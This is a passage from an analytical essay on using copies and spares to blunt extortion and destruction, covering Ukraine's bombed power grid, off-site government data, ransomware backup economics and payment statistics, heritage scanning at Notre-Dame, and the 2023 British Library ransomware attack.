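Russia has bombed Ukraine's power system repeatedly since October 2022, which makes it the largest recent test of these ideas. The system's autotransformers, which connect parts of the grid running at different voltages, are among its most valuable equipment. They can weigh more than 200 tonnes, and a new one may take a year or more to arrive. Ukraine has built protective structures around many of its transformers and collected spare equipment for the rest.

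*З вересня Росія завдала понад 350 ударів по українській енергетиці* (h.ua, 2026) reports figures that Denys Shmyhal gave in parliament on 30 October 2026, when he answered for the government. Since September, Russia had struck the energy system more than 350 times and damaged over 800 pieces of equipment, about 350 of them beyond repair. Ukraine could therefore hope to repair more than half of the damaged equipment. Shmyhal said that 235 transformers had a second level of protection. He thought the most effective structures were those with a rigid outer screen that sets off a weapon before it reaches the transformer.

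Shmyhal also said that a ballistic missile had hit a protected site only once in six months. This is weaker evidence for the protection than it seems, because a concrete shell does not make a missile less likely to hit. Russia may have aimed elsewhere or missed. Hryhorii Plachkov, a former head of Ukraine's nuclear regulator, warned that even concrete might not withstand systematic attacks, according to NV's *Russia aims to cut consumers off from nuclear plants by striking substations* (2026).

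There is better evidence that Russia has changed its targets. *Росія змінила тактику ударів по електропідстанціях* (Журавльов, 2026) reports that Ivan Yuryk, a board member of the grid operator Ukrenergo, described the change at a business conference in November. Repair crews could fix much of the damage from missiles and drones in two or three hours unless Russia struck again, so Russia began using cluster warheads that burst over whole substations. These wreck the switches, relays and measuring equipment around the well-protected autotransformers. The parts are smaller but very numerous, and Yuryk said the damage took a very long time to repair. *Russia changes tactics against Ukraine's grid to drag out repairs* (Katola, 2026) adds that replacements are slow to arrive.

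This is displacement within a single substation. The concrete may still have been worth building, because losing an autotransformer is worse than losing a set of switches. But a substation can't work without both, and Ukraine now has to protect or stockpile many more kinds of parts.

Mukhina reports that Ukraine had shielded only a third of its transformers by mid-November. *Семь из одиннадцати без защиты* (Бондаренко, 2026) reports that, according to the member of parliament Serhiy Nahorniak, only four of the 11 transformers at substations supplying Kyiv had protection. Shielding the power lines would be hopeless because they run for thousands of kilometres. In *Повністю захистити ЛЕП неможливо* (Куриленко, 2026), the power engineer Ivan Hryhoruk discusses how to build a grid that recovers easily instead.

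Recovery depends on spares. Yuryk said Ukrenergo had received more than €1 billion in donations since the start of 2022, and even more in loans, and had spent the money mainly on its emergency stock. Ukraine was short of contractors, as well as money, to build protection and carry out repairs. Few companies in the world make high-voltage equipment, so a country that waits for a threat before it orders spares will probably get them too late.

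#### Smaller power stations and imports

Ukraine has also tried to rely less on large power stations. In April 2024 Russian missiles destroyed the Trypilska plant south of Kyiv, which could produce 1,800 megawatts. If Ukraine had got the same power from five-megawatt gas engines, Russia would have had to destroy 360 of them. But the engines would still need gas, and Russia attacks gas facilities too, so a fuel shortage could shut down many engines at once.

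They also take time to install. By 1 September 2026, Ukraine had completed only 47% of its plans to prepare for the winter and still had a 300-megawatt gap in its power supply, according to *Russia keeps striking Ukraine's energy system* (Helme, 2026).

Ukraine still gets much of its electricity from a few nuclear plants. Plachkov argues that Russia is trying to cut consumers off from them by striking the substations that carry their power. Russia can do this without bombing a reactor.

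Ukraine connected its grid to the rest of Europe's in March 2022, which gave it a source of power that most Russian attacks could not reach. In autumn 2026 it was exporting less and importing more, but it still had to schedule power cuts, according to LB.ua's *Уже без оптимістичного сценарію* (2026). Imported power has to cross the border on a limited number of lines and then travel through Ukraine's damaged grid. LB.ua's *Росіяни намагаються погасити атомні станції і зупинити імпорт світла* (2026) reports that intelligence services warned that Russia planned to attack the cross-border connections.

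Russia attacked six large substations in four regions on the night of 11 November (h.ua, *Росія вночі атакувала шість великих електропідстанцій у чотирьох областях*, 2026). The N−1 rule offers no assurance against such an attack. Three days later, almost 700,000 families were without power. Yet Yuryk said in late November that Ukraine was managing to keep its power system going. Repairs, spares and protection seem to have prevented a general collapse, although nobody can say exactly how much worse the outages would have been without them.

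#### What the bombing can extract

Russia's bombing campaign is only partly extortion, because electricity also runs railways and weapons factories. But it gives Ukraine a reason to make concessions if it expects them to bring relief. Ukraine was still fighting in late 2026. Its ability to restore power may have made refusal more bearable. Another likely reason is that it doubted concessions would stop the attacks. Schelling pointed out that victims need some assurance that giving in will avert the harm, and President Zelensky said Russia had struck energy facilities 76 times in the week after Donald Trump announced an "energy ceasefire" in October, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Ukraine races to secure energy supplies ahead of winter*.

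Secrecy has helped the defence in a small way. Первак reports in *Сили РФ цілять у ЛЕП та трансформатори* that Ukraine's energy ministry asked people not to publish photographs of damaged facilities because Russia could use them to correct its aim. Secrecy is less useful for discouraging threats, because an attacker who does not know about a hidden stock of transformers will still expect the attack to hurt.

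### Government records abroad

A land register can be at least as important to a country as a power station, and it is much easier to move. Its value is in the information, so an up-to-date copy is as good as the original. Estonia, which suffered a wave of cyberattacks in 2007, agreed with Luxembourg in 2017 to open a "data embassy" there. Estonia keeps copies of essential records, such as the land and population registers, on its own servers in a data centre. The servers have legal protection much like an embassy's, so Luxembourg's officials cannot access or search them without Estonia's permission. If an invader destroyed every government computer in Tallinn, the record of who owned which house would still exist in Luxembourg.

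Ukraine had to do something similar in a hurry. Until February 2022, its government kept its data on servers in its own buildings. On 17 February, a week before the full invasion, parliament changed the law so that government data could move to the cloud, meaning computers that a company runs and rents out, often in another country. Officials then copied important registers to data centres abroad, partly by carrying suitcase-sized storage devices over the border. Microsoft later reported that one of Russia's early cruise missile attacks had targeted a government data centre, but by then destroying the building was no longer enough to destroy the state's records.

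Storing a copy abroad protects it from missiles, but not from an intruder with an administrator's password, and ransomware gangs look for connected backups too. It also gives the foreign government or company that holds the data some leverage. People still need electricity and a working connection to use the records, so a data embassy makes sure a service can return but doesn't keep it running through a blackout.

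Data centres abroad can become targets as well. In March 2026, during the war with Iran, drones struck two of Amazon's data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and a nearby strike damaged a third in Bahrain. Amazon divides each of its cloud regions into zones so that customers can keep working if one fails, but the strikes in the Emirates disrupted two of the three zones there at once. Customers with a copy in another part of the world could recover, while those who had relied on the zones to back one another up had prepared only for accidents.

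### AI data centres and hurried repairs

AI systems also depend on large, concentrated sites. *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*, a September 2026 ranking by the research group Epoch AI, lists Colossus 2, SpaceX's site in Tennessee, as the largest in operation. Its computing equipment could draw an estimated 946 megawatts, about as much as a large nuclear reactor produces. Such a site would be a valuable hostage to use against anyone whose AI did most of its work there.

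The AI could survive the loss of the site, because its owner can keep copies of the trained model elsewhere at little cost. Computing power is much harder to replace. If the AI's principals could move only to a site with a tenth of the capacity, it could do far less for them. As Christiano noted, a rival's machines depend on fragile infrastructure too. How much this evens out the two sides' bargaining positions depends on which side spreads its computing more widely and can rebuild it faster.

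Defenders can cause outages themselves by patching software too hastily. In November 2026 a series of outages hit Microsoft 365, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the National Security Agency, among others. The Associated Press reported in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* that there was no evidence of a common cause or a cyberattack. But organisations were hurrying to patch flaws that AI had found, and the American director of national intelligence blamed the agency's outage on this kind of work.

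Redundancy doesn't help if every machine receives the same faulty patch. In July 2024 a bad update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, including many that were supposed to take over when others failed. Operators can avoid this by updating a few machines first and waiting to see whether they keep working. The delay leaves the other machines open to attack for longer, so operators have to weigh the chance that somebody exploits the flaw the patch fixes during the delay against the chance that the patch crashes every machine.

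## Backups as a defence against ransom

In a ransomware attack, criminals get into an organisation's network and encrypt its files so that nobody can read them without a secret key. They then offer to sell the key. Two computer scientists, Adam Young and Moti Yung, described such attacks in 1996. The attacks became common after 2013, when criminals began using a program called CryptoLocker to collect ransoms in Bitcoin.

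In a ransomware attack, the hostage is the victim's access to its own data, and a backup can restore that access without the attacker's decryption key. Thousands of organisations a year have to choose between restoring their data and paying the ransom, and police forces and security companies count how many do each. This makes ransomware the best-measured case of copying as a defence against extortion.

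### How backups limit the ransom

*On the Economics of Ransomware* (Laszka, Farhang and Grossklags, 2017) models ransomware attacks as a two-stage game. Organisations decide how much effort to put into backups, while a gang chooses how hard to attack and how much to demand. The gang then breaks into some of the organisations, which decide whether to pay.

A victim that refuses to pay loses work worth L/b for good, where L is the loss at a backup effort of 1 and b is the actual effort, mainly how often the organisation copies its files. If it copies them ten times as often, its latest copy is on average a tenth as old, so it loses a tenth as much work. The victim pays only if the ransom is no more than L/b. If L is $1,000,000, the most a gang can get is $1,000,000 when b is 1 and $100,000 when b is 10. Dividing by b accounts for what the victim can restore, as the restorable share does in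 the exposure formula.

Backups also guard against broken disks, so an organisation would make some even without ransomware. Suppose each unit of effort costs $5,000 and disk failures cost $20,000/b on average. The cheapest choice is an effort of 2, at a total of $20,000. Suppose there is also a 6% chance of a ransomware attack, with L still at $1,000,000. The table compares an effort of 2 with an effort of 4, which is the best choice for an organisation that intends to refuse to pay.

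| Ransom | Expected cost if b = 2 | Expected cost if b = 4 | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| $600,000 | $50,000 (refuses) | $40,000 (refuses) | b = 4, refuse |
| $300,000 | $38,000 (pays) | $40,000 (refuses) | b = 2, pay |
| $100,000 | $26,000 (pays) | $31,000 (pays) | b = 2, pay |

If a gang is known to demand $600,000, the organisation doubles its backups and the gang gets nothing. At $300,000, risking the ransom is cheaper than making more backups, so the organisation makes no more than it would without ransomware. Gangs therefore have a reason to keep their demands low. Coveware's *Insider Threats Loom while Ransom Payment Rates Plummet* (2025) describes a gang called Akira whose cheap, high-volume attacks usually come with lower demands, and whose victims pay more often than average. That fits the model, although Akira's victims, which are mostly medium-sized, may also pay more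 often because they have worse backups.

Backups can also protect organisations that don't make them. For example, a gang might attack 100 organisations like this one in a campaign that costs $1.6 million and succeeds against six. If it demands $300,000 from each victim, it makes a profit of $200,000. If all 100 organisations raised their effort from 2 to 4, no victim would pay more than $250,000, so the gang could collect at most $1.5 million and would do better to stay away. Each organisation's expected cost would fall from $38,000 to $25,000. But with the gang gone, any one of them could save $5,000 by going back to an effort of 2, and if most of them did, the gang would return.

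Laszka and colleagues find a similar pattern when they simulate 100 organisations. If backups are very cheap, each organisation makes enough for its own needs to deter the gang. At a moderate cost, they all make fewer and suffer attacks that they could have deterred by acting together. When backups cost still more, deterrence is not worth the expense. In the simulations, the gang also concentrates on whichever group of organisations has more to lose, which leaves the other group better off. Improving the backups in hospitals might therefore send gangs to universities.

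The model assumes that the gang knows what the files are worth and that paying always brings them back. *Should the Ransomware be Paid?* (Fang, Xu and Zhao, 2020) drops both assumptions and finds that backups sometimes cost the victim more than they save.

### The Dutch cases

*Ransomware Economics*, by Meurs, Cartwright and colleagues in the Netherlands, compares what victims with and without backups did. It combines police reports with the files of a company that helps victims respond to attacks. Removing duplicates, failed attacks and attacks on individuals left 481 cases from 2019 to the start of 2023. For 391 of these, the records show both the state of the backups and whether the victim paid.

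| Backups | Victims | Paid | Share that paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 104 | 28 | 27% |
| Had backups but could recover nothing | 78 | 45 | 58% |
| Could recover part of the data | 87 | 24 | 28% |
| Could recover everything | 122 | 13 | 11% |

Victims with fully recoverable backups were about two and a half times less likely to pay than victims with none. The University of Twente reported in a press release that organisations with recoverable backups were up to 27.4 times less likely to pay, but 27.4 is an odds ratio. It compares the odds of paying, which are the chance of paying divided by the chance of not paying. If a victim without backups has a 50% chance of paying, dividing its odds by 27.4 reduces that chance to 3.5%, which is 14 times lower. A 90% chance falls to 25%, which is less than four times lower.

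The ratio comes from a regression that controls for other circumstances, such as insurance, revenue and whether the victim called in the response company. The simple odds ratio from the table is only about 3. The regression estimate is also imprecise because only 13 victims with full backups paid, and its standard error implies a range of roughly 8 to 90. Full backups are clearly associated with fewer payments, but the size of the difference is uncertain.

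*The Ransomware Pricing Paradox* (Meurs, Cartwright and colleagues, 2025) re-examines the same 481 attacks and divides the bargaining into stages. Of the victims, 119 (25%) paid. Those that could recover everything were less likely to negotiate, receive a discount or pay. Most of them seem not to have needed a deal, whereas the researchers had expected well-prepared victims to hold out for better terms. Backups that failed or only partly worked did not significantly reduce payment, although the earlier analysis had found a modest reduction for partial backups.

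None of this proves that the backups caused the refusals. An organisation that keeps its backups in working order probably looks after the rest of its network too, so an attack may do less damage there. The high payment rate among victims whose backups failed also suggests that organisations with backups differ from those without in other ways. A failed backup is very unlikely to make a victim keener to pay than having no backup, but organisations with valuable data are more likely both to keep backups and to pay when they fail. Payment rates also varied with the source of the data. Only 21% of victims found solely in police files paid, compared with 52% of the response company's clients, who may have been in worse trouble when they called. Finally, data on successful attacks could not show whether a gang had given up because too few victims would pay.

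Most gangs in the Dutch cases kept their word once paid, probably because a reputation for cheating would lose them future ransoms. But of the 119 payers, three never received a key, eight received one that came late or did not work properly, and nine faced a further demand. One company without backups paid €10,000, and the gang then demanded about €1.3 million more, claiming that the price had been per server. The company refused and spent €2.5 million to €3.5 million on recovery instead. *Victim decision making during ransomware attacks*, a 2026 Australian government study, warns that payment does not guarantee that data will be restored or kept secret, and that it can make another attack more likely.

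### Attacks on the backups

If a backup cuts the most a gang can demand from $1,000,000 to $100,000, the gang has a strong reason to destroy it before encrypting anything. Adam's *The impact of compromised backups on ransomware outcomes* reports an early 2024 survey of 2,974 people whose organisations had suffered ransomware attacks. The attackers tried to compromise the backups in 94% of cases, and 57% of these attempts succeeded, so about 54% of victims had their backups compromised.

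Among victims whose data was encrypted, 67% paid the ransom if attackers had also compromised their backups, compared with 36% if the backups were intact. The median demand was $2.3 million in the first group and $1 million in the second. These gaps probably overstate the effect of losing a backup, since organisations that let intruders reach their backups tend to have weaker security. The success rate of attempts to compromise backups ranged from 30% in technology and telecoms to 79% in energy and utilities.

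This is a deliberate common-cause failure. If the organisation with a backup effort of 10 had a 54% chance of losing its backups in an attack, the most it would pay would average about $590,000, nearly six times the $100,000 predicted by the model. Copying more often to the same place would barely help, because even if it eliminated all loss when the backups survived, the average would still be $540,000.

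### Stolen secrets

Gangs also steal copies of the data and threaten to publish them. Backups don't help against this, because they restore access to the data but cannot make it secret again. Each unencrypted backup also gives gangs another place to steal the data from. Similarly, each copy of a person's mind, if anyone could make one, might be a new hostage. Keeping less data is safer, because gangs cannot steal customer files that a company has already deleted.

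People seem to value secrecy about as much as access. Gassmann, Gourmelon and Benenson (2024) asked more than 800 Germans to imagine an attack on their own computers. To get their data back, 43.7% would have paid, and 38.6% would have paid to keep them private, a difference that could be due to chance. In the Dutch data, Meurs and colleagues found that theft made no significant difference to whether victims paid after controlling for other factors. Among victims that did pay, those whose data had been stolen paid much more, by a factor of 4.4 in the paper's results but 5.5 in its abstract.

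So far, stealing data has mostly earned extortionists less than encrypting it, even though a backup cannot keep stolen data secret. Coveware, a company that helps victims deal with extortionists, has followed a gang called CL0P, which repeatedly found a flaw in widely used business software and stole data from many of the software's users at once. Coveware's *Why Zero-Day Downstream Mass Data Extortion Campaigns are Losing Their Bite* (2026) estimates how many organisations each campaign affected and what share paid. The last column multiplies these figures to give the estimated number of organisations that paid.

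| Software | Year | Organisations affected | Share that paid | Implied number of payers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accellion | 2021 | more than 100 | 25% | 25 or more |
| GoAnywhere | 2023 | 100–150 | 20% | 20–30 |
| MOVEit | 2023 | 2,000–3,000 | 2.5% | 50–75 |
| Cleo | 2024 | several hundred | none recorded | none recorded |

More victims may have paid in the MOVEit campaign than in the first one, even though the payment rate was ten times lower, so a low rate does not always mean that extortion has failed. By 2024, however, even attacking many victims at once no longer seemed to help. Coveware thought the Cleo data were not very sensitive. But in 2025 CL0P stole valuable business data from users of an Oracle product, most of whom could not work out what it had taken, and the payment response was still among the weakest so far.

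Paying a gang to delete stolen data is unreliable because the victim can't check that every copy is gone. It can test a decryption key before paying, by asking the gang to unlock a few files. When police took over the LockBit gang's systems in 2024, they found data that the gang had promised to delete. In 2026, leaked chat logs from the Silent Ransom Group identified several victims that had paid to keep their attacks quiet, according to Coveware's *The Silent Ransom Group Leak Shows Why Paying for Silence Fails* (2026). Paying also doesn't usually remove a company's legal duty to tell its customers about the theft.

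As with other threats, the value of paying depends on how much it lowers the risk. A company that doubts the gang's promise not to publish its secrets therefore has little to gain by paying, although the secrets are as vulnerable as before and their publication may harm it badly.

Some victims still pay large ransoms. In the second quarter of 2026, the Silent Ransom Group gained access to law firms by deception, sometimes sending people to the office posing as computer technicians, and threatened to publish clients' records. Coveware's *Adverse cyber extortions are more common than commonly advised* reports that the firms made a few very large payments, which helped raise the average ransom among Coveware's cases to $1.88 million, while the median was $150,000. Law firms' business depends on confidentiality, so they may think it worth paying for even a doubtful promise not to publish.

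### Why the payment figures differ

Published payment rates for 2026 range from 15% to 48%, largely because they cover different groups of victims. The highest is from *The State of Ransomware 2026* (2026), a survey commissioned by Sophos, which sells security products. It covered 2,158 organisations in 17 countries, each with 100 to 5,000 employees and all attacked within the past year. Of the 1,214 whose data the attackers had encrypted, 66% used backups to recover and 48% paid. Respondents could give more than one answer, and only 2% recovered nothing, so at least 16% must have both used backups and paid. Some of these may have had incomplete backups, and others may have paid to recover faster or to keep stolen data private.

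Coveware's figures come only from cases it handled, and many of those involve theft without encryption, which made up 2% of the attacks in the Sophos survey. Help Net Security's *Ransomware, extortion groups adapt as payment rates reach historic lows* reports that 23% of Coveware's clients paid in the third quarter of 2025, and 19% of those that suffered theft alone. In the second quarter of 2026, the overall rate fell to a record low and the rate for theft alone was 15%. Both rose slightly in the third quarter. Coveware belongs to Veeam, which sells backup software, so it has a commercial interest in persuading people that prepared victims need not pay.

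Much of the gap disappears when the figures refer to similar groups. If hardly anyone in the Sophos survey paid unless the attackers had encrypted their data, then about 27% of all attacked organisations paid. That is close to the 25% in the Dutch data and not far above Coveware's 23%. The comparison is rough because Sophos also counts attacks that the victim stopped in time, and few of those victims would need to hire Coveware.

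Small samples also make payment rates hard to interpret. *Fewer Ransomware Victims Pay. Those Who Do Pay More, GuidePoint Finds* (Hinton, 2026) reports that clients of the security company GuidePoint paid in just under 21% of its 29 negotiations in the third quarter of 2026, compared with 50% of 18 a year before. That is about six payments, down from nine. Two more payments would have raised the latest rate to 28%.

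Fewer payments should discourage attacks, but there is little sign of that yet. *Ransomware gangs keep multiplying, even as fewer victims pay* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that gangs named a record 2,830 victims on their websites in the third quarter of 2026, and that the number of active gangs rose from 91 to 117 in three months. The victim count may exaggerate the growth, since gangs mostly name those that refuse to pay. If gangs attacked 1,000 organisations in each period and the share paying fell from 50% to 20%, the number named could rise from 500 to 800 with no increase in attacks. One gang also published a batch of cases that appear to be old.

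Even so, the business evidently still attracts newcomers. Coveware's clients who paid a ransom in the third quarter paid $1.03 million on average. If about a fifth of clients paid, the average attack brought in around $200,000. Gangs would give up only if better backups pushed that figure below the cost of an attack, and attacks that start with a phone call or a stolen password are cheap. Coveware expects some gangs to go back to encryption now that data theft has become less profitable, which would make backups more important again.

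### Backups that survive an attack

A backup lowers exposure only if an intruder who reaches the original can't also reach the copy. The copy needs to be separate, with its own passwords, and preferably offline, like a tape on a shelf. Sophos also recommends immutable storage, which prevents files from being changed or deleted for a set period. Offline copies are usually older than connected ones, so less work can be recovered from them. If an organisation with L at $1,000,000 makes connected copies with an effort of 10 and offline ones with an effort of 2, it will pay up to $100,000 if both survive and up to $500,000 if only the offline copies do. If it had only connected copies, an intruder could destroy them and raise that limit to $1,000,000.

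Many organisations find out too late that their backups don't work. Of the 287 Dutch victims in the table that had backups, only 122 could recover everything. Meurs and colleagues could not establish why the other backups failed. Attackers had deleted some, but others may have been out of date or wrongly set up. Keeping backups off-site is not enough. Meurs and colleagues cite an industry study in which off-site backups failed more often than cloud backups, possibly because they are harder to maintain. The only sure test is to practise restoring the data. After an attack, staff also need to clean the network before they restore any files. Two Dutch victims restored theirs too hastily and were infected again within days.

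The L/b rule leaves out recovery time, because in the model an interruption costs the same whether or not the victim pays. In the Sophos survey, 55% of victims had fully recovered within a week, but 17% needed more than a month. Suppose a company with L at $1,000,000 and a backup effort of 10 loses $50,000 for every day it is closed. It could reopen in five days with the gang's key but would need 20 days to restore its backups, perhaps because, like the British Library in 2023, it has safe copies but no working systems to put them on. Paying would save it $750,000 in lost business, on top of the $100,000 given by L/b, so it would pay up to $850,000 even though its backups would save nearly all its data. If it could restore them in six days, it would pay at most $150,000, and if it could do so in three, it would pay nothing.

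## Copying cultural heritage

A company that restores its accounts from a backup recovers everything it needs, because a correct copy is as good as the original. Even perfect photographs can't replace a Rembrandt that a museum has lost.

The American philosopher Nelson Goodman explained the difference in *Languages of Art* (1968). In a definition reprinted in the University of Antwerp's *autographic*, he calls a work autographic if even the most exact duplicate of it does not count as genuine. Paintings are autographic, but music is allographic, which means that any correct copy of a score is as genuine as the composer's own. The philosopher Peter Lamarque has argued that nobody can forge an existing poem or symphony, because the attempt only produces another copy of it, though *Literary Indiscernibles, Referential Forgery, and the Possibility of Allographic Art* rejects this argument.

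Goodman's distinction gives a rough way to sort heritage by how much a copy can save.

| Kind of heritage | What a good copy saves | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Novel or score | The whole work | The author's own manuscript |
| Recording or film | Nearly everything, if it comes from the master | The original tape or negative |
| Software | The code | The machines and other programs it needs |
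| Painting | The image | The object the artist made |
| Building | The shape, and a guide for rebuilders | The old materials and what they could still reveal |
| Living tradition | A record of some performances | The people who know how to do it |

Copying a novel protects it from being lost with its manuscript. Until somebody copies it, a fire can destroy it as permanently as a painting.

Whether a copy can replace a building depends largely on what people count as the same building. A second Taj Mahal would not be the Taj Mahal, although two houses built from one plan can be equally genuine. At Ise in Japan, carpenters have rebuilt the main shrines about every 20 years since the seventh century, apart from a long gap during the civil wars, and worshippers treat each new building as the same shrine. Because the carpenters already plan to replace the shrines, their skills would make a better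 hostage than the buildings.

### What the scans of Notre-Dame were good for

A laser scanner measures the distance to each point its beam hits, and a computer combines these measurements into a three-dimensional "point cloud". Photogrammetry produces a similar model from overlapping photographs. The software finds the same spot in several pictures and calculates its position.

In 2010 Andrew Tallon, an art historian at Vassar College, scanned Notre-Dame in Paris to study how Gothic builders made it stand up. CNRS News' *A Digital Twin for Notre-Dame* reports that the scan recorded about a billion points, and The Art Newspaper (2019) gives its margin of error as five millimetres. Another team scanned the medieval timber roof frame. According to the scanning firm's figures in Structurae's *Reconstruction of Notre-Dame*, that survey consisted of 150 scans and recorded three to five billion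 points, or one or two per square millimetre.

A scan with a small margin of error can still miss fine detail if its points are far apart. The scanning firm says Tallon's points were roughly a centimetre apart, while *Faceting the post-disaster built heritage reconstruction process within the digital twin framework* (Gros, Guillem and colleagues, 2023) gives an average of 0.8 points per millimetre. At the wider spacing, the scan would record the curve of a vault well but miss most of the chisel marks.

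On 15 April 2019 a fire destroyed most of Notre-Dame's roof, and the falling spire broke through the vaults. The architects used Andrew Tallon's laser scan of the cathedral to design the temporary wooden frames that supported each vault and flying buttress. One of them told Vassar College that the scan let them rebuild the vaults "without any hesitation" about their size or shape.

The carpenters who rebuilt Notre-Dame's roof frame had precise measurements that two architecture students, Rémi Fromont and Cédric Trentesaux, had made a few years before the fire. GPS World's *3D point cloud guides restoration of Notre Dame Cathedral* therefore goes too far in calling Tallon's scans the only truly accurate measurements of the building. According to The Art Newspaper's *Green wood, axes and oaks* (2024), the carpenters also needed 1,300 tall, slender oaks and people who could square green timber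 with an axe. Craftsmen had kept those skills alive, and a scan could not have supplied them. The rebuilding took five years and cost about €700 million, all from donations.

One collapsed arch in the nave shows how far a scan can help with restoration. Researchers identified 76 of its 79 fallen stones in the rubble and had studied 71 by the time Gros and colleagues published their paper. They printed the arch's outline from Tallon's scan on a 15-by-10-metre tarpaulin and tried to lay the stones out on it. They found places for 36 but were certain of only four.

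The researchers then built a computer model that matched the stones' widths, notches and carved crosses to places in the arch, with an average confidence of 33%. They used 13,000 photographs from the clearance of the rubble to work out where 31 of the stones had landed. Adding those positions raised the model's confidence to 62%, and adding the groups of stones they had matched on the tarpaulin raised it to 74%. The scan supplied the shape of the arch, but much of the evidence about which stone belonged where came from the ruins.

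A scanner also records only the surfaces it can reach, as *Integrated Use of Measurements for the Structural Diagnosis in Historical Vaulted Buildings* notes. At Notre-Dame, the fire exposed iron staples that the medieval builders had hidden in the masonry. According to CNRS News, scientists had examined only a few cores of wood from the roof before the fire, but afterwards they had whole charred beams. Tree rings in those beams can show what the weather was like when the oaks were growing. An attack that destroyed the beams would have destroyed this evidence too, and researchers could not have used the scans to answer questions that nobody had thought of when the scans were made.

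### Replicas at Lascaux and Palmyra

Visitors nearly ruined the painted cave of Lascaux in south-west France. It opened to the public in 1948, and by the 1950s more than a thousand people a day were bringing in warmth, moisture and carbon dioxide. Algae spread over the walls, and the government closed the cave in 1963. Twenty years later a replica of its two most famous galleries opened about 200 metres away, after artists had spent years copying the paintings by hand. A nearly complete replica, based on laser scans, opened in 2016 and cost about €57 million.

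The replicas draw hundreds of thousands of visitors a year. If somebody destroyed the cave, tourists could still see much the same thing, although archaeologists would lose the real pigments and rock. The replicas can also protect the cave itself, because fewer people need to go near it and it is easier to keep locked.

The ancient city of Palmyra in Syria had no such preparation. The militant group Islamic State captured it in May 2015 and blew up two of its greatest temples and its monumental arch within five months. Researchers had to reconstruct the temples digitally from photographs that tourists and archaeologists had taken for other purposes. These photographs covered the temples unevenly, since visitors photograph a famous façade far more often than the back of a wall. Bassel Khartabil, a Syrian software developer, had begun making digital models of Palmyra before the war. The government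 arrested him in 2012 and later executed him, but other volunteers continued the project and released models for anyone to use.

In April 2016 the Institute for Digital Archaeology, a British group, put up a marble copy of the Palmyra arch that Islamic State had destroyed. The copy, which stood in London's Trafalgar Square, was carved by machines from a computer model and was well below full size. Critics complained that it lacked the original's detail, and that many of the real stones still lay on the ground at Palmyra, where masons might one day put them back. Such a copy keeps the arch in public memory and may help to raise money for repairs. It could hardly have deterred Islamic State, which wanted publicity for the destruction and wasn't demanding anything in return for sparing the arch.

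### Keeping digital copies for centuries

Many museums and archives had already digitised part of their collections when Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, but often kept the files on servers in the same city as the originals. A single missile or power cut could make both unavailable. Within a week, three researchers outside the country had started Saving Ukrainian Cultural Heritage Online (SUCHO). With more than 1,500 volunteers, they copied over 5,000 websites, about 50 terabytes, to computers abroad. They copied the website of the state archive in Kharkiv shortly before it went offline.

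SUCHO could save only what was already online, so a letter that no archivist had photographed remained as exposed as before. Some websites also build each page from a database when a visitor requests it, so a program that follows links may miss most of their content.

The copies must also be kept intact. In the late 1990s, librarians at Stanford University began a system called LOCKSS, short for "Lots of Copies Keep Stuff Safe". Each participating library holds its own copy of the same journals, and the libraries' computers regularly poll one another to compare copies. If a library's copy disagrees with a large majority of the others, the library replaces it with a good one. If the vote is close, the system alerts its operators, because accidental damage rarely affects so many copies.

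The polls make it hard to corrupt the record. Suppose an attacker controls a fifth of the computers, each poll samples ten at random, and a library replaces its copy only when at least eight disagree with it. The attacker would win about one poll in 13,000. LOCKSS also limits how often computers can hold polls, which gives people time to notice an attack. But if all the libraries run the same software, a flaw in it could cause a shared failure that extra copies cannot prevent.

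Even an undamaged file is useless if nothing can open it. In 1986 the BBC published a survey of British life on laser discs to mark 900 years since the Domesday Book. By 2002 the Domesday Book itself was still readable, but hardly any working players for the discs were left, and researchers had to write a program that imitated the original computer. Archivists keep files readable either by converting them to newer formats, which may introduce errors, or by maintaining software that imitates old machines.

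Germany copies its most important archives onto microfilm, which anyone can read with a light and a magnifying glass. Since 1975 it has stored the films in the Barbarastollen, a disused mine tunnel in the Black Forest. The tunnel holds more than a billion images in sealed steel drums, and the film should last about 500 years. When Cologne's city archive collapsed in 2009, films of some of the buried documents were safe in the tunnel.

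The Arctic World Archive, which a Norwegian company opened in 2017 in a former coal mine on Svalbard, uses film to hold digital data as well. The software company GitHub stored 21 terabytes of computer code there in 2020, on 186 reels. People would need a scanner and a decoding program to read it, so the film also carries written instructions. Hackers can't reach film in a mine, but researchers can't get documents from it quickly, so an archive still needs online copies, which criminals can attack.

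### The attack on the British Library

In October 2023 a ransomware gang called Rhysida attacked the British Library, which holds Britain's national collection of books, manuscripts, recordings and web pages. The library's *Learning lessons from the cyber-attack* (2024) is an unusually frank account of the attack.

The earliest trace of the intruders dates from 11.29 pm on Wednesday 25 October, and within three minutes they were moving around the network. Monitoring software blocked the suspicious activity at 12.21 am. Staff scanned for weaknesses and studied the logs, but found nothing obviously malicious. They reset the account's password and unblocked the account later that day. The library now thinks the intruders were exploring the network to prepare for the main attack.

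At 1.30 am on Saturday, 440 gigabytes of data left the library's network. Nobody noticed until 7.35, when a member of the technology team couldn't log in. With email down, the crisis committee met by WhatsApp video call at ten.

The intruders probably got in with a stolen or guessed password for a server that outside contractors and administrators used to work remotely. The library required a second proof of identity for email and other cloud services, but not for this server. It had exempted such systems in 2020 because of cost and practicality, and later admitted that it may have underestimated the risk. *Statement on British Library's 2023 ransomware attack* (2025), from the ICO, the British data-protection regulator, also attributes the attack's escalation to the lack of this check on an administrator's account.

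The gang took about 600 gigabytes, or nearly half a million documents. It copied whole sections of the finance, technology and personnel departments' drives, and searched elsewhere for file names containing words such as "passport" and "confidential". It then encrypted data and destroyed servers. The library did not pay or contact the gang, in line with national policy for publicly funded bodies. Rhysida put the data up for auction at an opening price of 20 bitcoin (then about £600,000) and later published most of it.

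In December the library confirmed that it had unaffected backups of its digitised books, born-digital material and the records that describe them. But it had nowhere to restore them, because the gang had destroyed so many servers and much of the old software would not run on new, secure ones. A searchable catalogue returned only on 15 January 2024. In March readers still could not use the library's online journals or digital theses collection.

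Readers also lost access to many printed books. The books were undamaged, but the automated vaults in Yorkshire depended on the computers, so readers could order only about half the physical collection by volume. Digitisation had made the originals easier to use, but it also let attackers block access to them. Exhibitions and talks did better than planned during the same months because they needed little from the damaged systems.

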